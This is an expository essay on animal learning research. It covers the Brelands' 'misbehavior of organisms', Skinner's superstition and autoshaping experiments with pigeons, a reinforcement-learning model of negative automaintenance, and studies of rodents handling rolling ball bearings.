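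The Brelands considered it untenable to assume that animals come to the laboratory as blank slates, that differences between species are insignificant, and that all responses can be conditioned about equally well to all stimuli. After 14 years of training animals, they concluded that nobody could adequately understand, predict or control a species' behavior without knowing its instincts, its evolutionary history and its place in its natural surroundings. They said they had recently gotten more practical help from ethologists, who study animals' natural behavior, than from American learning laboratories.

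The Brelands called their examples "a clear and utter failure of conditioning theory", but the evidence for the three points does not support so strong a claim. A pig that roots coins is not a blank slate, and the differences between pigs and chickens mattered to anyone running an exhibit. A theory in which food strengthens behavior could explain both facts by adding that animals bring some behavior with them. The more serious difficulty is that the trained act declined while it was still earning food, and the theory had no obvious explanation for that.

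### Skinner's reply

Skinner answered in a 1966 article on the evolutionary and individual origins of behavior, which later became a chapter of *Contingencies of Reinforcement*. He quoted the three assumptions and wrote that "no reputable student of animal behavior has ever taken the position" they describe. He also defended the earlier behaviorist John B. Watson, who had a reputation for denying that behavior is inherited but had studied inherited behavior carefully.

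This may be fair as a statement about what behaviorists had written. But the Brelands had called the assumptions tacit. They complained that psychologists worked as if the assumptions were true, which a psychologist can do without ever having defended them in print.

Describing his own methods, Skinner explained that experimenters choose signals the animal can perceive, rewards that work for it, and acts that suit its body. They don't require a monkey to peck a disk with its nose or a pigeon to flip a toggle switch. They also avoid stimuli that set off disruptive behavior. The results then show what he called "an extraordinary uniformity over a wide range of species."

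Skinner was right that he didn't believe all acts are equally easy to condition, since nobody who believed that would take these precautions. But the precautions make species look more alike than they are. An experimenter who excludes awkward acts and disruptive stimuli won't learn from the results how often they cause trouble. The Brelands chose acts that would amuse a paying audience, so they encountered some of the trouble Skinner had avoided.

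Keller Breland died in 1965, and in 1976 Marian married Robert Bailey, another animal trainer. The couple returned to the question in *Misbehavior* (Bailey and Bailey, 1993). They wrote that many proponents of behavior analysis, the field that grew out of Skinner's work, had once failed to recognize how much species differences mattered. They thought that by 1993 the vast majority accepted instinctive behavior, though perhaps under another name.

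Skinner discussed the pigs and the capsule chickens and accepted that the intruding behavior probably came from the species' natural ways of getting food. He called this conclusion "plausible" and "not disturbing". His one reservation was that the Brelands had used only food as a reinforcer, so nobody could be sure the animals treated the objects like food because they were working for food. This is a good objection, because if a thirsty pig carrying coins for water had rooted them just as much, working for food would explain little of the rooting.

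Skinner also denied that instinct generally wins. He said that one kind of behavior often displaces another during training, and that the intruding behavior may be learned or unlearned. In his example from the wartime missile project, training disrupted a pigeon's eating. The hungry pigeon had earned food on a schedule that made it peck very rapidly at a target. It began to peck at its food just as rapidly, too fast to get the grain into its beak, and started to starve.

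The pigeon is a reasonable counterexample to any claim that inborn behavior always overpowers learned behavior. But the report covers only one bird, with no more experimental control than the Brelands had. The case is also not exactly the reverse of the pigs', because the pigeon already pecked to eat and training had changed only the speed. Saying that one kind of behavior gave way to another describes the change without explaining it, and Skinner did not say why the pigs worked well for weeks before they slowed down, or why some chickens dragged capsules when pecking would have fed them.

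### Did the Brelands give up on conditioning?

Many readers took the 1961 paper as a rejection of Skinner's whole approach. In a 2001 interview published by CattleDog Publishing, Marian Breland Bailey said that the paper "didn't mean that we were abandoning operant conditioning or behavior analysis at all", and that people needed to look at other animals because they had forgotten how. She thought her outspoken first husband had probably said things that people misunderstood. Skinner also took the paper as an abandonment at first, but, she said, "we made up with him."

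Her account is milder than parts of the original, where the Brelands declared that conditioning theory had failed. But they also wrote that they did not mean to disparage conditioning techniques, only to point out weaknesses in the philosophy behind them. Consistent with this distinction, their company went on training animals with food rewards, and it trained more than 15,000 animals in 47 years.

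### How strong is the evidence?

The Brelands were running a business, and their paper is a set of field reports. They chose their examples "more or less at random" from what they called a great number of similar experiences, and did not say how many. They reported proportions only for the chickens on the platform and the chickens with capsules, without saying how many birds each figure was based on. For the pigs, they gave a duration and a distance, but not how long the same trip took when the pigs were working well, or how many pigs slowed down. They wrote that the problem developed in "pig after pig", while the University of Central Arkansas's *Evolutionary Influences* says "some of the pigs".

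The Brelands had no control groups, which matters most for their finding about hunger. They reported that the pigs' rooting grew stronger after they made the animals hungrier. But the rooting had already been getting worse every day, and they kept no pigs at the original level of hunger for comparison, so it might have grown just as much without the extra hunger. The safer conclusion is that extra hunger did not stop the rooting.

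The chickens with capsules come closest to an experiment, because the same birds worked with stationary capsules before rolling ones. But the capsules started rolling at the same stage that the birds started pulling the loop, and by then the birds had earned a good deal of food from capsules. The movement, the new routine or the longer experience with food could each have contributed to the grabbing.

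The paper also mentions several other failures in passing. Porpoises and whales swallowed the balls and inner tubes they were supposed to work with. Cats would not leave the feeder, rabbits would not go to it, and hamsters in a glass case stopped working after four or five rewards. Trainers had trouble getting many species to make sounds for food, and getting a cow to kick. Some of these animals may never have learned the act properly, which would make them more like Shettleworth's face-washing hamsters than like the pigs. Counting all these failures as drift makes it look more common than the detailed cases establish.

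Thousands of other animals did what the Brelands had trained them to do, including about four-fifths of the chickens with capsules, so drift was not the usual result of rewarding an animal with food. But dividing the handful of known failures by 6,000 would not give the rate of drift. According to the University of Central Arkansas page, the company based many of its exhibits on what animals already did. A duck dabbles in water for food, for example, and appears to play a guitar when it dabbles at the strings, so the trained act had little to drift toward. The Brelands also dropped or redesigned exhibits that went wrong, which makes their successful shows a selected sample too.

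The later paper *A Touchscreen Device for Behavioral Testing in Pigs* reports that rooting caused problems with a screen that pigs could press for food, and that the pigs broke the first device. Moving the food dispenser and limiting access to the space under the screen solved some of the problems. This confirms that rooting interferes with trained tasks, but it doesn't show that rooting gradually replaces an act a pig has already mastered.

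The company's other shows suggest that the difficulty was quite specific. Its raccoons played basketball, according to University of Central Arkansas' *A Brief History*, so raccoons could presumably learn to let go of a ball, even though they struggled to let go of a pair of coins. The Brelands also trained a rabbit, Buck Bunny, to save money in a bank for a television commercial. Perhaps rabbits are better suited than pigs to handling coins for food, since they don't root for their meals. But the commercial doesn't show that the rabbit's behavior lasted, because a commercial needs only one good take, and the pigs also performed well for the first few weeks.

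## Pigeons that peck without being rewarded for it

The Brelands' animals all had to do something to earn their food, so it is hard to tell how much of their odd behavior came from the reward and how much from expecting to eat. An experimenter can separate the two by feeding an animal regardless of what it does. Skinner did this with pigeons in the 1940s, before the Brelands described drift, and concluded that food strengthens behavior even when it follows an act by chance.

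### Food every 15 seconds

In *'Superstition' in the Pigeon* (1948), Skinner reported an experiment with eight pigeons at 75% of their well-fed weight. Each bird spent a few minutes a day in a cage. Every 15 seconds a clock brought a food hopper within reach for five seconds, regardless of what the bird was doing.

Six of the eight birds developed habits so distinct that two observers agreed perfectly on how often each one occurred. One bird turned counterclockwise two or three times between feedings. Another kept thrusting its head into an upper corner of the cage, and a third tossed its head as if lifting an invisible bar. Two swung their heads and bodies like pendulums. The sixth made pecking or brushing movements toward the floor without touching it.

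Skinner thought the explanation was obvious. The bird does more of whatever it happened to be doing when the food arrived, so it is more likely to be doing the same thing when food next arrives. Many repetitions bring no food, but if the feedings are close together, a second coincidence comes before the effect of the first has worn off. He called the result a sort of superstition and compared it to a bowler twisting an arm to steer a ball he has already released.

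If this is right, short intervals should work better than long ones. Skinner imagined taking a hundred photographs of a pigeon two seconds after the hopper closed. They would look much alike, with the bird still near the hopper, whereas a hundred taken after ten seconds would show it all over the cage. A bird that is fed again quickly is therefore more likely to be doing what it was doing at the last feeding. Skinner did find 15 seconds much more effective than a minute, although once a bird had formed a habit, he could lengthen the interval without the bird losing it.

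One bird's habit changed over many hours from a sharp movement of the head into a hop from the right foot to the left. When Skinner stopped the feedings, the bird hopped more than 10,000 times before the hopping nearly stopped. Feeding it by the clock revived the hop. But after a second extinction, feeding it by the clock made it walk around the cage instead. The bowler's twist takes its form from movements that do steer a ball. Skinner thought the pigeons' habits did not come from useful movements in this way, because they varied so much from bird to bird. He was still investigating whether pigeons have any inborn behavior suited to producing a particular effect.

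### The last few seconds before food

Staddon and Simmelhag (1971), in *The "Superstition" Experiment*, repeated the procedure and recorded the birds' behavior in much more detail. Four of the six pigeons got free food, and the other two had to peck a lit key to get food. The free food came either every 12 seconds or at varying intervals that averaged eight seconds, with 64 feedings in a session. Simmelhag watched the birds and pressed buttons to record 16 kinds of behavior, so the records show what each bird was doing in each second after it had eaten.

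Once the birds had settled down, their behavior between feedings fell into two groups. In the first part of the interval, they turned, flapped their wings, moved along the wall or walked about with their beaks to the ceiling. Staddon and Simmelhag called these interim activities, and they differed from bird to bird. With food every 12 seconds, the terminal response began about six to eight seconds after the last feeding and usually continued until the next. All four birds eventually had the same terminal response, which was pecking at the wall around the feeder.

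The pecking followed the chance of food quite closely. On the variable schedule, no interval lasted between 13 and 21 seconds, so a bird still waiting after 13 seconds would get no food for several more. Two of the birds pecked a little less around then.

Staddon and Simmelhag suggested that Skinner had sometimes been watching interim activities, which can be more striking than the terminal response, especially early in training. This would explain why his birds behaved so differently from one another, but it doesn't account for the hopping bird. That bird started to hop 10 to 20 seconds after eating and continued until the next feeding, so hopping was its terminal response.

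The order in which the habits appeared is harder to reconcile with Skinner's account. During the first few sessions, three of the four birds mostly kept their heads in the feeder opening. Food followed this act more often than any other, so accidental reinforcement should have made it permanent. Instead, the birds abruptly switched to pecking. One bird that had never been in an experiment went through seven sessions, or about 450 feedings, without pecking the wall, then began in the eighth session at almost full strength. Another newcomer first pecked in its 28th session. Once a bird had started pecking, it never changed to another terminal response in the 45 to 140 sessions that followed.

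The sample was only four birds, and two of them had been in earlier experiments, where they may have learned to peck for food. But the two new birds also ended up pecking.

When Staddon and Simmelhag began giving two of these birds food only for pecking a lit key, the birds behaved much as before and pecked no faster. They suspected that in many standard experiments, requiring a peck for food mainly determines where a pigeon pecks. The last step of Skinner's own shaping procedure fits this idea, since the bird supplied the peck itself.

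### Where behavior comes from and what reward removes

Staddon and Simmelhag used these results to argue for separating principles of variation, which describe what an animal does in a situation before reward has had any effect, from principles of reinforcement, which describe how reward then selects from that behavior. They borrowed the division from Darwin, who could explain how selection worked on differences between animals without knowing how heredity produced them. They thought psychologists were in a similar position, knowing a good deal about which acts last under a given schedule of food but very little about where the acts come from.

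Staddon and Simmelhag listed several possible sources of behavior. An animal may repeat what it did in a similar place, or combine several past experiences into something new. Some situations bring out acts typical of the species, such as the defense reactions that Bolles described in frightened rats. An animal may also come to react to a signal for food as it does to food itself, which they called stimulus substitution. Skinner's comparison of shaping to sculpting in clay implies that behavior varies in small steps and in no particular direction. Staddon and Simmelhag thought it could also vary in large, organized pieces. If so, what a trainer can achieve depends heavily on which pieces the animal produces.

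They went further and proposed that reinforcement only eliminates behavior. On this view, food removes the acts less closely connected with it until one act takes over, rather than strengthening the act it follows. They conceded that both accounts predict the same settled behavior, because one act comes to predominate either way.

They also used this idea to argue against Skinner. When food comes regardless of what the bird does, no act has an advantage, so reinforcement has nothing to select. They compared Skinner to someone who breeds white mice for 20 generations without regard to color and then credits "accidental selection" for the white offspring.

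The comparison is clever but assumes the point in dispute. Food sometimes follows an act by chance, and a pigeon may be unable to tell this from food the act produced. In Galbicka and colleagues' experiment, rats learned to make longer runs of presses that earned them no extra food, so it isn't absurd to think that food strengthens whatever came just before it. The birds that stopped putting their heads in the feeder are a better argument, because they gave up the act that had been paired with food by chance most often.

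Staddon and Simmelhag also anticipated the objection that they could invent a new principle of variation for every result and so explain "everything—and nothing." They answered that their list of principles was provisional and that psychologists still had to distinguish variation from selection to make progress. The answer is fair, but the distinction predicts little until someone says in advance which act a situation will produce.

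### Four pigeons that did not peck

Stimulus substitution predicts that if regular food makes the end of the interval a signal for eating, pigeons should peck, because that is how they eat. Timberlake and Lucas (1985), in *The Basis of Superstitious Behavior*, gave four pigeons food every 15 seconds, 40 times a day for 20 days. They used a larger chamber than usual so that nearby walls would have less effect on where the birds faced. Every three seconds, observers recorded what each bird was doing. In tests of the method, pairs of observers agreed more than 90% of the time.

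All four birds quickly came to behave in nearly the same way. They often circled away from the hopper just after it closed, then spent the rest of the interval close to the hopper wall. There they bobbed their heads, stepped from side to side, bumped the wall with their breasts and scratched it with their feet. This activity appeared within the first two days, though one bird often stood almost still beside the hopper instead. None of the birds pecked the wall, even though all four had already been through the kind of training that gets pigeons to peck a lit key.

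Neither earlier explanation accounts for this well. Chance pairings should have given different birds different habits, and a reaction carried over from eating should have included pecking. Several of Skinner's rituals, such as the pendulum movement, look like parts of the pattern that all these birds shared.

Differences in the amount of training may explain some of the disagreement about pecking. Staddon and Simmelhag's slowest bird had more than 2,300 feedings before it first pecked, whereas Timberlake and Lucas's first experiment ended after 800. In later experiments, Timberlake and Lucas sometimes saw pecking in particular strains of pigeon and after longer training. They could also change what the birds did at the wall by making food depend on it, but only within limits.

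The position of the food also affected how the pigeons moved. When Timberlake and Lucas put the hopper in the middle of the floor of a large chamber, the pigeons stopped moving along the wall and circled, much as pigeons do when looking for food on the ground. Timberlake and Lucas concluded that frequent food brings out parts of a pigeon's normal search for food, and that the surroundings help determine which parts. This explains the results better than the idea that the behavior arose by chance or was simply a substitute for eating, though they developed it partly from these same results.

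Skinner stood by his original observation. In *Upon Further Reflection*, he wrote that he had repeated it many times, often in lectures, and that a pigeon fed every 20 seconds soon develops a ritual "of unpredictable topography," meaning that nobody can predict its form. But a lecture demonstration with one bird can't show this, because it requires comparing several birds. When Timberlake and Lucas did so, they found much more similarity than difference.

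### A light before the food

In these experiments, the pigeons could predict food only from the time since the last feeding. Paul Brown and Herbert Jenkins added a visible signal in 1968. They lit a key on the wall for a few seconds and then gave the bird food, whether or not it had done anything. According to Staddon and Simmelhag, the light in such experiments typically lasts eight seconds, and a hungry pigeon usually starts pecking the key after fewer than a hundred pairings of light and food.

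Brown and Jenkins called this autoshaping. The birds became excited when the light came on, then moved toward the key, and finally pecked it. Their behavior went through something like the stages of shaping without a trainer rewarding each one. Dayan, Niv and colleagues (2006), in *The misbehavior of value and the discipline of the will*, note that autoshaping produces reliable pecking sooner than giving food only after a peck. The light helps to produce the first peck, which a trainer who rewards only complete pecks has to wait for.

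The procedure is the same as Pavlov's with the metronome, but the dog salivated, while the pigeon walks up to the signal and pecks it. This result made the key peck, Skinner's standard example of an operant in pigeons, look like a Pavlovian reaction.

In *The Form of the Auto-Shaped Response with Food or Water Reinforcers*, Jenkins and Moore (1973) examined what the pecks looked like. They filmed pigeons with high-speed cameras, measured the force of each contact with the key and asked judges to rate the movements. Hungry birds whose key signaled grain pecked the key the way they pecked grain. Thirsty birds whose key signaled water made a movement that resembled drinking.

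Skinner had noted that the Brelands' reports lacked this kind of evidence, because their animals worked only for food. In pigeons, at least, the form of the peck changes with the reward.

However, a pigeon does not simply mistake the key for grain. Staddon and Simmelhag mention an experiment in which Howard Rachlin got pigeons to peck a lit key that signaled a reduction in electric shock, although it is not clear that shock makes pigeons peck. In another, Murray Sidman and F. G. Fletcher used a similar method to get rhesus monkeys to push a lit key, although monkeys don't eat by pushing. Stimulus substitution also does not explain why the birds peck at the light rather than at the feeder, where the food appears.

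### Pecks that cancel the food

Someone who agreed with Skinner could still explain autoshaping by accidental reinforcement. Whatever caused the first peck, food followed it a few seconds later, so ordinary reinforcement could have kept the bird pecking.

Williams and Williams (1969) tested this with the omission procedure in *Auto-Maintenance in the Pigeon*. They lit the key before food as usual, but if the pigeon pecked it, the light went out and no food came on that trial. The birds kept pecking, even though a pigeon that ignored the key would have been fed every time.

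Accidental reinforcement cannot easily explain this, because a peck on the lit key never led to food on the same trial. The light was followed by food only on trials when the bird did not peck, but those trials kept the light a signal for food and so helped to maintain the pecking. If the bird had pecked on every trial, food would never have followed the light, and the pecking should eventually have faded.

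In a second experiment, Williams and Williams controlled for the possibility that the pecking had spread from some other stimulus or was a reaction to a change in the light. In two more experiments, they added keys that did nothing when the birds pecked them, to see how this affected pecking at the key where a peck prevented food.

Another possibility is that turning off the light was itself rewarding. In ordinary autoshaping the light goes off as the food arrives, so a pigeon might come to value the key going dark. Schwartz, in *The Role Of Positive Conditioned Reinforcement In The Maintenance Of Keypecking*, changed the procedure so that a peck canceled the food but left the light on. The pigeons still pecked on 50% to 66% of trials. In a similar test elsewhere, however, three of four pigeons stopped pecking once they could no longer turn the light off immediately. Turning off the light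 may therefore help sustain pecking in some birds, but Schwartz's pigeons kept pecking without it.

### How much the birds learned from losing food

*The Role Of The Response-Reinforcer Contingency In Negative Automaintenance* (Schwartz and Williams, 1972) showed that the consequences of pecking did affect these birds. Eight pigeons saw a red key on some trials and a white key on others. A peck on the red key canceled the food. Pecks on the white key did not affect whether food came, but the experimenters matched the frequency of food on white trials to what the bird had received on red ones, so food followed both colors equally often. This is the same idea as Page and Neuringer's yoked control.

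All eight birds pecked the white key substantially more than the red one. They also preferred it when both keys were lit at once, and when the experimenters exchanged the colors, their behavior changed accordingly. The pigeons had therefore learned something about the effects of pecking, but not enough to stop pecking.

Schwartz and Williams suggested in a companion paper, *Two Different Kinds Of Key Peck In The Pigeon*, that pigeons make two kinds of pecks. When pecks canceled food, nearly all lasted less than 20 milliseconds. When pigeons had to peck to earn food, their pecks generally lasted two to five times as long, although the first ones were short under either rule. Rewarding long pecks changed how often they occurred, but rewarding short ones did not. Schwartz and Williams proposed that short pecks are part of the pigeon's normal feeding behavior and increase whenever food is around,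 while long pecks depend on their consequences. If they were right, an experimenter who counts all pecks together is combining two kinds of behavior that are affected differently by reward.

Whether pigeons peck also depends on what the light signals. Schwartz (1973), in *Maintenance Of Keypecking In Pigeons By A Food Avoidance*, used one key color to signal food and another to signal electric shock, and a peck canceled either one. Contrary to what the consequences alone would predict, the pigeons pecked on food trials, which lost them the food, but did not peck on shock trials, when a peck would have prevented the shock.

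The omission rule can have a much stronger effect than the first experiments suggested. In *Negative Automaintenance Omission Training Is Effective* (2006), Sanabria, Sitomer and Killeen applied the rule to 12 pigeons for 17 to 27 sessions. Some had previously had 14 to 16 sessions of ordinary autoshaping, some had had 168 to 237, and others had briefly earned food by pecking. Whatever their history, the birds nearly stopped pecking, averaging 1.3 pecks a minute. A model fitted to the decline estimated a final rate close to the operant level.

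Schwartz counted the trials with a peck, whereas Sanabria and colleagues counted pecks per minute, so the results are not directly comparable. But if the rate of 1.3 pecks a minute covers only the time when the key was lit, and each light lasted eight seconds, the birds pecked about once every six trials. That is far below the 50% to 66% of trials in which Schwartz's pigeons pecked, and hard to reconcile with the persistent pigeons that Lewon and Domjan describe.

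The strength of the effect therefore varies considerably between experiments, for unclear reasons. A signal for food can make a pigeon start pecking even when pecks aren't rewarded, and can keep it pecking even when this makes it lose food. But losing the food can also nearly eliminate the pecking. The Brelands' pigs had less reason to stop than these pigeons did, since rooting at a coin delayed their food but didn't cancel it.

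### A model with two influences on one choice

Dayan and colleagues tried to represent this conflict in a reinforcement learning model. In the usual model, a learner estimates how much reward each action brings and comes to prefer the one that brings more. It treats pecking like any other action, so it learns not to peck when pecking loses food. Dayan and colleagues kept this kind of learning but added a direct push toward pecking, which grows as the light becomes a better signal for food.

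On each trial their model pigeon either withholds its peck, called N, and gets a reward of 1, or pecks, called G, and gets 0. It learns three numbers, which all start at zero. The first, v, is the reward it expects when the light comes on. The other two, qN and qG, are the rewards it expects from withholding and from pecking. After trial t, with reward r(t), the first number changes by

v(t + 1) = v(t) + η(r(t) − v(t)).

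The learning rate, η, is the fraction of the error that the pigeon corrects each time. The same rule updates qG after a trial on which the bird pecked and qN after a trial on which it did not.

The pigeon then compares the two actions. Learning from consequences favors an action by the amount its expected reward exceeds the average, which is qN − v for withholding and qG − v for pecking. The Pavlovian push favors only pecking, and its size is v. A number ω, between 0 and 1, sets how much weight the push gets, and learning from consequences gets the rest:

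Withhold: (1 − ω)(qN − v)

Peck: (1 − ω)(qG − v) + ωv

Subtracting the second from the first gives the probability of withholding:

p(N) = 1 / (1 + e^(−x)), where x = μ[(1 − ω)(qN − qG) − ωv].

If x is zero, the pigeon is equally likely to peck or withhold. The number μ determines how consistently it takes the favored action.

With μ = 5, ω = 0.8 and η = 0.1, a pigeon that happens to withhold on the first trial gets food, so v and qN both rise to 0.1, and qG stays at zero. Then x = 5 × (0.2 × 0.1 − 0.8 × 0.1) = −0.3, and the chance that it withholds on the next trial falls from 50% to 43%. The food rewarded the pigeon for withholding, but it also made the light more attractive, which made the pigeon more likely to peck overall. Without the Pavlovian push, the same food would have raised the chance of withholding to 62%.

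After many trials the pigeon has learned the rule, with qN close to 1 and qG close to 0. Since it gets food exactly when it withholds, v settles at the same value as p(N). The equation then has one solution, with p(N) at about 0.38. The advantage of withholding contributes 0.2 × 1 = 0.2 and the push toward pecking contributes 0.8 × 0.38 = 0.30, so the pigeon pecks on most trials, about 62 in 100, and loses its food each time. If it pecked less, the light would predict food more reliably and the push would grow, while more pecking would weaken the push.

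The result depends heavily on the weight of the push. These figures all use μ = 5, after learning has settled.

| Weight of the push (ω) | Trials with a peck, per 100 | Feedings, per 100 trials |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 99 |
| 0.2 | 5 | 95 |
| 0.67 | 50 | 50 |
| 0.8 | 62 | 38 |
| 1 | 76 | 24 |

Even a pigeon whose pecking was driven entirely by the signal for food would hold back on about a quarter of trials, because pecking cancels the food and the signal would otherwise stop predicting it.

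Like the real pigeons in Schwartz and Williams's comparison, the model pigeon pecks less when pecks cancel the food, but it doesn't stop. Suppose a second light brings food on 38% of trials whatever the pigeon does. Withholding pecks then has no advantage, so only the push to peck remains. With ω still at 0.8, the equation gives pecks on about 82% of these trials, compared with 62% when pecks cancel the food.

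This success is limited, because Dayan and colleagues chose the weight to illustrate the effect and did not measure it in any bird. With μ at 5, a weight between about 0.67 and 0.85 would match Schwartz's pigeons, and a weight of about 0.4 would match one peck in six trials, as in the rough calculation for Sanabria and colleagues' birds. Because the weight can be adjusted to fit both results, the model does not explain why they differ. Dayan and colleagues also specified that the push favors pecking. The model therefore shows what such a push would do, but does not explain why pigeons have it or why it favors pecking.

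Dayan and colleagues expected animals in general to give fairly high weight to approaching signs of food, since this must usually have helped them to eat. The tendency does harm when the direct route is the wrong one. In an experiment by Wayne Hershberger, chicks could reach food only by running away from it, and they could not learn to do so. The psychologist Wolfgang Köhler described a similar problem in dogs with food on the far side of a fence. Dogs released well back from the food ran around the fence, but dogs released close to it ran straight at the food and never reached it. Dayan and colleagues simulated this kind of failure in a maze by adding a light that had previously signaled food. As they gave the light more weight, it drew the simulated animal off its route to the real food from more and more starting points.

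With a fixed weight, the model does not reproduce drift. The model pigeon starts by pecking half the time and gets worse, whereas the Brelands' pigs first learned to carry coins quickly and slowed down weeks later. Dayan and colleagues suggested that a change in the kind of control might explain this. Early in training, an animal may choose by working out what each action will lead to, so it can recognize that giving in to the push will lose it food. With practice, it relies more on habit, using stored values without considering outcomes, and the Pavlovian push then has relatively more influence.

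On this account, long practice would make the pigs' coin-carrying more vulnerable, though most trainers would expect it to become more secure. Dayan and colleagues had no direct evidence for the account, but they proposed a test. Damage to certain brain regions is known to make rats rely more on planning or more on habit. If the account is right, such damage should also change how often the rats misbehave.

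## Rats handling ball bearings: tests of what causes drift

Boakes et al. (1978), in *A study of misbehavior*, gave rats a small version of the Brelands' piggy-bank task under controlled conditions. The Brelands had not controlled the conditions in which their pigs carried coins, and the pigeons in controlled autoshaping experiments had no object to carry. Each rat had to get a ball bearing and drop it into a hole to receive food or water. Many of the rats were slow to deliver the balls, and they often tried to chew them before letting go.

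Boakes et al. ran four experiments with the same rats. The rats tended to take longer to deliver a ball for food than for water, so the type of reinforcer seemed to matter for them. This bears on Skinner's objection that the Brelands had used only food as a reinforcer.

The rats were even slower with nylon balls. Nylon is softer than steel, so these balls may have been better to chew, but they also differ from bearings in weight and smell.

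Hunger mattered less than the Brelands' report suggests. Boakes et al. varied how long the rats had gone without food and how much they were fed before a session. Neither detectably affected how long the rats took to deliver a ball, although other measures of their performance changed. These results therefore don't support the idea that extra hunger made the Brelands' pigs root more.

The same rats took part in all four experiments, so what they learned in one could have affected the next, but a final experiment with new rats gave similar results. These experiments are better evidence that chewing interferes with a trained task than that chewing gradually replaces the task, as it would in drift.

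### Skinner's chimney

Boakes et al. could not explain why earlier studies in which animals exchanged tokens for food had not reported the same problem. A possible explanation comes from William Timberlake, who had studied the "superstitious" pigeons with Lucas. In *Integrating niche-related and general process approaches in the study of learning* (2001), he argued that experimenters keep adjusting their equipment and procedures until the animals respond vigorously and reliably. This tuning, as he called it, removes misbehavior before anyone reports it.

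One of his examples is Skinner's rat, Pliny, which dropped marbles into a tube for food. According to Timberlake, who had discussed it with Skinner, Skinner built the tube as a chimney around the hole because the rat kept mouthing the marble and pulling it back as it disappeared. So Pliny had behaved rather like the Brelands' raccoon. The rat's later success may have owed as much to the chimney as to the order of its training.

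Timberlake had a similar experience when he tried to build levers for rats from scratch. The rats nosed under the levers, chewed them, tugged at them and shook them. He suspected that Skinner had settled on a lever of a certain shape and length partly because rats would press it with their paws instead of gnawing it. This is a guess, but Skinner did describe changing his apparatus to get the kind of response he wanted.

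Timberlake wrote that misbehavior is "more the rule than the exception" when someone tries to train a new act or a new species. He based this on experience and gave no count. A reviewer of his paper objected that there is nothing wrong with fitting the equipment to the animal. Timberlake agreed, but he wanted researchers to consider the animal's natural behavior from the start, instead of finding out what worked by trial and error.

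### What each explanation predicts

Boakes et al. thought their results fit a competition between two relationships. Food follows the ball, so the ball becomes a signal for food, as in Pavlovian conditioning. The rat also gets food by dropping the ball, as in operant conditioning. The ball therefore attracts the rat, but the rat is rewarded for letting go of it. Dayan and colleagues put the same kind of conflict into their model of the pigeon.

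This leaves open why a rat that is drawn to the ball should chew it. There are at least three explanations.

Accidental reinforcement may explain the drift. A rat that chews a ball and then drops it gets food soon after chewing, so the food may strengthen chewing as well as dropping. If so, different rats should develop different habits. It is not clear why food should slow the rats more than water does, since either would follow the chewing.

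**Stimulus substitution** is the hypothesis that the rat reacts to the ball as it would to the reward. It should pick up and chew the ball if the reward is a food pellet, and do something more like drinking if the reward is water. This fits the difference in how rats behave with food and water rewards. But a rat has no need to chase a pellet lying in a tray, so under this hypothesis it should not chase the ball either.

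A **behavior system** is an organized set of innate acts that a species uses for one function, such as feeding. Timberlake divided feeding into a general search for distant food, a focused search for nearby food, handling and eating, and another focused search around the place where the animal has just eaten. The acts that appear depend on how soon food is due and what the signal for it is like. A small moving object that is followed by food has some of the features of an insect, so a rat should chase, seize and bite it, even if the food is a dry pellet.

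These explanations can be hard to separate in the deposit task because chewing always comes before food and is also how rats eat. Using a ball that the rat doesn't have to deliver helps separate them.

### A ball that only signals food

Timberlake, G. Wahl and D. King published experiments on rats and rolling ball bearings in 1982. Timberlake and Washburne (1989) summarize this and related work in *Feeding ecology and laboratory predatory behavior toward live and artificial moving prey*. Laboratory rats with no experience of live prey responded vigorously to a rolling bearing that predicted food. They chased, seized, carried and bit it, and turned it in their forepaws, much as rats do with insects. Pairing the ball with food was enough to make rats approach and touch it more often.

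The rats therefore did not need a reward for handling the ball, and their behavior included much more than eating. This counts against stimulus substitution, at least if the ball is supposed to stand in for a pellet. Timberlake and Melcer found further evidence against it in 1988. Earlier poisoning stopped rats from eating, but they still made predatory responses to the ball. If they had been treating the ball as the food it signaled, those responses should have stopped too.

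Accidental reinforcement is harder to rule out completely, because food still followed whatever the rat had been doing with the ball. But it does not explain why the rat's behavior looks so much like hunting. In a later experiment, a computer program selected which acts to reinforce while rats learned to deposit bearings. The rats still handled and chewed the balls excessively, even though these acts brought less reinforcement.

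### Seven rodents and a cricket

An explanation based on behavior systems can become circular if the only evidence for a hunting system is that the animal treated a ball like prey. Timberlake and Washburne avoided this by ranking seven rodent species by their diet in the wild, using field reports of stomach contents and feeding. They then tested whether the ranking predicted how laboratory-raised animals would behave.

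The researchers first dropped a live cricket into the home cage of each of six animals per species. Grasshopper mice, which eat mostly animal prey, began eating the cricket after about nine seconds on average. White-footed mice took more than two minutes. The cotton rats never approached it.

In the second experiment, four other animals of each species saw an eight-millimeter ball bearing roll through a box ten times a day. The ball was in the box for just under four seconds unless the animal interfered. For the first four days, the ball came without food. After some training with the feeder, the animals got food as the ball left, whatever they had done. This stage lasted ten days. For the next 12 days, they got food only if they touched the ball. The table lists the species from most to least predatory, with the percentage of balls the animals touched near the end of each stage.

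| Species | Killed the cricket | Ball alone | Ball followed by food | Food only for touching |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Grasshopper mouse | 100% | 20% | 7.5% | 37.5% |
| California mouse | 100% | 15% | 10% | 52.5% |
| Deer mouse | 83% | 7.5% | 12.5% | 57.5% |
| White-footed mouse | 83% | 2.5% | 7.5% | 42.5% |
| Mongolian gerbil | 33% | 10% | 5% | 5% |
| Egyptian spiny mouse | 33% | 0% | 2.5% | 7.5% |
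| Cotton rat | 0% | 5% | 0% | 0% |

With so few animals and only ten balls a day, differences of a few percentage points mean little. But the species split clearly in the last column, where touching the ball brought food: the four more predatory species touched it on at least 37.5% of trials, and the others on at most 7.5%.

Gerbils originally touched the ball more often than white-footed mice did, yet reward greatly increased touching only in the mice. The operant level, or how often an animal performs a behavior before it is rewarded, therefore does not explain the difference between the species. It did not explain Shettleworth's results with hamsters either.

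Shaping helped two gerbils. Timberlake and Washburne rewarded them first for turning toward the ball, then for approaching it and finally for touching it, and the gerbils came to touch it on 30% to 40% of trials. The same method made no noticeable difference to the grasshopper mice, spiny mice or cotton rats they tried it on. So the gerbils' difficulty was partly that they rarely touched the ball in a way that could be rewarded, but this was not true of every species.

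Each species also handled the ball in a way that resembled how it hunted. California mice struck both crickets and balls with their two front paws. Deer mice and white-footed mice approached both slowly, with squinting eyes and wrinkled noses. Spiny mice ran alongside both and bit at them. All the animals were working for the same pellets, so a reaction to the pellets seems unlikely to have produced such different behavior.

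The ranking did not predict the behavior of the grasshopper mice, which were the best hunters but touched the ball less than the three species below them. Timberlake and Washburne suggested that specialized hunters may quickly learn to tell a smoothly rolling, inedible ball from prey. That is plausible, but they proposed it after seeing the result. The cotton rats hardly moved or ate once the balls or crickets had appeared, apparently because they were frightened, so they are not much use for comparing feeding behavior.

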